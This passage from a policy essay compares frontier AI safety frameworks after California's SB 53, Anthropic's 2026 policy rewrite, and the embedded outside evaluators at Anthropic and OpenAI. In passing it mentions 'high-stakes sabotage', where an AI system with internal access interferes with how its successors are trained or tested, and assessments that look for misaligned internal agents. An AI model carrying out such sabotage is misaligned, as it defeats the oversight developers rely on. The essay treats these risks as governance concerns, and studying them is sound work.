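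The separation also has legal consequences. SB 53 requires a company to comply with its frontier AI framework, which OpenAI states is its Frontier Governance Framework. If OpenAI broke a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it would not automatically violate that duty. It could still be liable for a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, because the rule against such statements applies wherever they are made. The two documents also overlap, since the Frontier Governance Framework refers readers to an appendix of the older Preparedness Framework for details of OpenAI's governance.

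The law can therefore make companies' compliance documents more alike while their voluntary frameworks diverge. Anthropic's and OpenAI's voluntary frameworks show little of the law's effect, while their compliance documents make the two companies' thinking look more similar than it is.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have one framework each, which makes the law's effect harder to isolate. In April 2026, DeepMind added a one-paragraph description of its internal governance, as item 9 requires. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this section thin. DeepMind's only reference to SB 53 is a link, in its footnote of influences, to Anthropic's announcement about complying with the law. DeepMind may have learned how to respond to the law partly from Anthropic's example.

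### A law built on company practice

SB 53 grew out of a failed attempt at stricter regulation, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and convened a working group of experts to propose a better approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025, and legislators cited it in SB 53's findings, which are reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025).

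Legislators also acknowledged that they were drawing on company practice. They wrote in their findings that major developers had "already voluntarily" established frameworks, and the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* repeats the passage. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 before it passed, described the bill as formalising what responsible labs were doing. It had an interest in a law that would hold its rivals to a practice it already followed, but its account matches the legislature's.

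METR's counts also show that the elements SB 53 covers were more common in company frameworks. Five of METR's nine common elements are among the California law's ten subjects: capability thresholds, deployment safeguards, weight security, accountability and updating the policy. On average, each of these appeared in 8.2 of the nine frameworks that companies published after the first three. The other four appeared in an average of 5.3. SB 53 does not ask companies to state when they would halt deployment, when they would halt development, how they would draw out a model's full abilities, or how often they would test.

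So California mostly required what was already common and left out what many companies had avoided. Legislators could have done this without consulting any such count, because companies are least likely to oppose bills requiring the commitments they adopt most readily, and a stricter bill had just failed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found the same pattern more widely. The most demanding state bills stalled, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

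Some of SB 53's requirements were new to many companies, especially the duty to report to the state on internal use. None of the four documents has a heading for that subject, which suggests that a legal requirement doesn't always get much space in a framework.

### Can a company still drop its framework?

Anthropic argued that the law prevents companies from "quietly" abandoning their commitments as models improve or competition grows. A large developer can no longer legally withdraw its framework, but it can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification.

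There is little evidence so far that SB 53 has stopped any company from withdrawing its framework. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all still had frameworks in 2026, but none had withdrawn one before SB 53 either.

xAI's revision shows how much a company can remove. Its December version set two numerical limits for releasing a model, one on dishonesty and the other on how often the model answers forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. It also promised to add more. The June version has neither limit. Where xAI had named the public benchmarks it uses to test for help with weapons, it now writes that it "may utilize" public and internal ones. This is the kind of vagueness that the law rewards, though benchmarks also go out of date and xAI may have had better tests. Dropping both limits looks like a material change, which would require a published justification. The June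 document doesn't contain one, but xAI could have published it separately.

The law may do more to make companies keep the promises that remain. In the week Newsom signed SB 53, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had violated its own framework, which was voluntary at the time. Since January 2026, a large developer that did the same could face a penalty if the Attorney General found out. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

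California could tighten these rules, since the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Congress could also override them. In early June 2026, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, and two members of Congress released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act. Anthropic argued the same month that Congress should leave state laws alone unless it enacts a rigorous federal regime. If a weaker federal law displaced SB 53, companies would again be free to withdraw their frameworks, except where EU rules or their own promises still bound them.

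## How rivals responded to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy less than eight weeks after SB 53 came into force. Version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced some of the company's firmest promises with published plans and regular reports. The Seoul commitments and the EU Code didn't change, so rivals' later changes may show whether they had been following Anthropic.

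The effect of Anthropic's rewrite on its rivals is hard to isolate, because in the same months companies were also adjusting to California's law, preparing for EU enforcement in August and training much stronger models.

### What Anthropic changed

The most disputed change concerned pausing. Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied that it would stop if it couldn't put those measures in place. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 dropped that language. They add that the 2024 footnote about competitors had already made the promise weaker than many people thought. In version 3.1, Anthropic made clear that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but it doesn't promise to.

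Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do. The two differ greatly for a model that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even the best-equipped states couldn't steal or misuse it, and that the developer's own staff, including the chief executive, couldn't cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep central logs of its critical development work, and systematically test how its models behave, but it could do all of this and still be unable to make that argument.

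Many of these plans appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which Anthropic grades its own progress. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. By 2 April Anthropic had reported meeting two goals by launching the security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

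The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. A system card describes one model at its release, whereas a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models and any internal ones that add significantly to the risk. Anthropic has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. It could therefore conclude that the risk is high and continue anyway, provided it explains why. Williams and Freund doubt that this would alarm the public as much as a pause would.

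Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report both covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and leaves out so much from its public version that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. The reviewer receives an almost complete copy, and Anthropic asks it to publish its opinion within 30 days. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

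None of Anthropic's models required a review in February, but Anthropic was already running trials. In May, METR (2026) published a review from one of these trials, which covered the first Risk Report's section on automated research. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report and released both an original and an updated version of its own review.

Anthropic also revised its list of dangers. It added high-stakes sabotage, in which an AI system with wide access inside a company interferes with how its successors are trained or tested. It divided chemical and biological weapons into known and novel ones. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with its references to cyberattacks, without explaining why. Williams and Freund suggest Anthropic may no longer have expected those risks to be catastrophic.

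### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic had found its thresholds harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

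Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and no single company could put in place some of the safeguards it might need later. RAND describes its highest security standard as "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause.

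OpenAI and Google DeepMind face much the same difficulties as Anthropic. If they had loosened their frameworks soon after its 2026 rewrite, they might have been copying Anthropic, or they might have reached the same conclusion from their own tests and costs.

Anthropic made four smaller revisions by July. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and required its approval of the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose where it had removed material from a public Risk Report. It also cut the group of employees entitled to read a completely unredacted report from everyone with regular clearance to a minimum of 200 people. None of these versions restored the implied promise to pause.

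### Did rivals adopt the reports and roadmaps?

Williams and Freund hoped that other companies would adopt Risk Reports and Roadmaps. They also worried that companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more open in return.

Risk Reports are a poor test of Anthropic's influence because regulators now require something similar. Williams and Freund note that the contents broadly match California's required summaries on internal use and the EU Code's required reports on each model. A rival that started publishing regular risk reports might be following Anthropic, or it might be reusing documents its lawyers had already prepared. Another might write such reports but show them only to officials.

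OpenAI's nearest equivalent may be its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. They resemble the "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends. But Anthropic had borrowed from safety-case methods for version 2.0 of its policy, so both companies drew on an older idea.

The Roadmap is a better test of direct borrowing, since neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a company to publish safety goals and grade itself on them. No rival seems to have added a similar roadmap to its framework by early December.

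In early 2026, METR organised a pilot outside assessment of Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR was assessing the danger from misaligned AI agents that developers use internally, which is close to Anthropic's new category of high-stakes sabotage. The assessment period began on 16 February, eight days before Anthropic published version 3.0, so the other companies can't have joined in response to its publication.

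### Did they weaken their commitments?

Microsoft revised its framework in the same month as Anthropic, which left it almost no time to respond.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April, is more plausibly a response to Anthropic's rewrite. It added a rule about rivals' models just after Anthropic had emphasized the argument that one company's restraint may achieve little. But OpenAI already had a similar rule, and DeepMind also added early-warning levels, so it didn't simply relax its framework.

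Of Anthropic's rivals, xAI most clearly weakened its framework in these months, removing its numerical limits in June. xAI might have felt freer to do this after Anthropic gave up firmer promises, but its framework shares sentences with OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's, so it more likely followed their example.

Meta renamed its safety framework the Advanced AI Scaling Framework in April. Anthropic's framework had used "scaling" in its title since 2023, but METR and the British government had also used the word, so the new name is little evidence that Meta borrowed from Anthropic.

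The law evidently mattered more to rivals than Anthropic's example when they decided whether to cover cyberattacks. Anthropic removed cyberattacks from the dangers listed in its voluntary policy, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all covered them in the documents they published between April and June. SB 53 and the EU Code both require companies to deal with cyberattacks, and Anthropic still covers them in its separate compliance framework.

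### OpenAI's planned rewrite

OpenAI announced in August, six months after Anthropic's rewrite, that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Its stated reasons concerned its own systems. Constantin reports that OpenAI thought the framework, which dated mostly from December 2023, was unsuitable for the models it was now building. OpenAI also cited Astra's possible Critical rating and the Hugging Face breach.

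OpenAI also paused development, which Anthropic had just stopped promising to do. It stopped work on Astra, interrupted about two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. The Preparedness Framework already provided for a halt at the Critical level, so OpenAI was broadly following its own policy. It's unclear how much OpenAI lost by pausing, since it announced Astra only two weeks later. Still, Williams and Freund had been particularly worried that rivals would weaken their commitments to pause, and OpenAI hadn't done so by then.

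OpenAI's new framework could still resemble version 3 of Anthropic's RSP. If OpenAI separates its own plans from recommendations for the industry, or promises a roadmap, Anthropic would be the obvious source of the idea, even though OpenAI decided to rewrite its framework for other reasons.

### Outside assessors

In November OpenAI let four outside organisations begin assessing its work from inside the company. Its first framework, in 2023, had already provided for independent audits, and *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published three months before Anthropic's rewrite, called third-party assessments critical. So the general idea of outside assessment didn't come from version 3 of the RSP.

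Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company with permanent access, in an essay that Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) covered on 12 September. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise the same day. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), public concern about the Hugging Face breach was also high at the time, so Altman had other reasons to act.

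The White House then supplied a template, an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Under the accord, companies should have four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

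OpenAI presented its November programme as a way of complying with the accord and, as Mowshowitz points out, didn't mention Altman's earlier promise to embed assessors. Altman made that promise seventeen days before the accord, which calls for an outside evaluator but doesn't require one to work inside the company. The accord may have encouraged OpenAI to carry out a plan it already had.

The table compares OpenAI's programme with two different arrangements at Anthropic.

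| | Anthropic's external review, February 2026 | Anthropic's embedded evaluators, from September 2026 | OpenAI's embedded assessments, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders examine | A finished Risk Report | Models in training, company decisions and safety commitments | Selected questions about alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
| Access | An almost complete copy of the report | Comparable to an employee's | Resources chosen for each assessment |
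| Duration | About 30 days for each review | Permanent, as Amodei promised | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo Research |
| Publication | Public commentary | METR publishes its risk assessments | Public findings, with some restrictions |

OpenAI's programme is much closer to Anthropic's September promise than to the external review in the RSP. Altman probably borrowed the idea of embedding outsiders from Amodei's announcement, not from Anthropic's framework, given the date and the similar level of access Altman promised. This is the clearest sign of direct borrowing from Anthropic in 2026.

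The companies had no detailed model to copy. Six days after the two promises, Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Four days later, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for assessors, including time for a company to fix problems before publication.

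Anthropic and OpenAI also both chose METR as an evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR as one of four assessors, along with Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. At OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task), including failures that existing tests may have missed. If METR asks both companies for the same records, their practices could become more alike without either copying the other.

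Critics thought OpenAI had delivered less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with "scoped rules of access". If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

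Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer said that a monitoring system had failed for a week, Apollo could report the failure only if it found the gap in the records or OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes its six-week pilot as an initial exercise.

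### Too soon to tell?

A little over nine months passed between Anthropic's rewrite on 24 February and early December. Google DeepMind has revised its framework every seven to nine months, so version 3.1 came out about when expected, and Google DeepMind's staff had probably drafted much of it before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI revises its Preparedness Framework less often.

OpenAI included its own version of Capability Reports six months after Anthropic introduced them, which gives a rough idea of how long borrowing takes. By that standard, rivals have had time to copy something from version 3 of the RSP. But OpenAI hasn't published its new framework, where a borrowed feature would most likely appear, so the fact that it hasn't mentioned roadmaps is only weak evidence against borrowing. For the same reason, Google DeepMind's next version will be more informative than its last one.

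Outsiders may also find it harder to tell where any new similarities come from. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but didn't release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If several companies begin to test their models in the same way, they may be following that unpublished framework.

### Negotiating a limit in public

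OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to discuss a common rule openly. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing one.

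They suggested perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N words of a passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). In practice models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same. If the probabilities for a two-word passage are 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would require companies to show that their safeguards were adequate before going below a set value.

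Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. For instance, two models could have the same perplexity even if one had been trained on software tasks for several extra months and become far better at finding security flaws. A company at the limit could keep making its model more dangerous through such training without improving its score.

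In this kind of exchange, Anthropic can object before OpenAI has settled the rule, and OpenAI can change it in response, whereas a company that copies a finished clause has no influence over it. The companies arguing about the limit's terms are also the ones that would have to obey it, while a template usually comes from a third party such as METR or a government. The Frontier Model Forum's working groups may involve similar bargaining, but their discussions are private.

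A negotiated limit could also address Anthropic's main reason for its February rewrite, that a company restraining itself alone may fall behind, because each company could make its restraint conditional on the others'. OpenAI and Anthropic had not agreed on a limit by early December. If they do, and both add it to their frameworks, readers will learn little from the publication dates about who influenced whom, because both companies will have helped write it. Google DeepMind or Meta could then adopt the same limit as a template written by two competitors, without having taken part in the negotiations.
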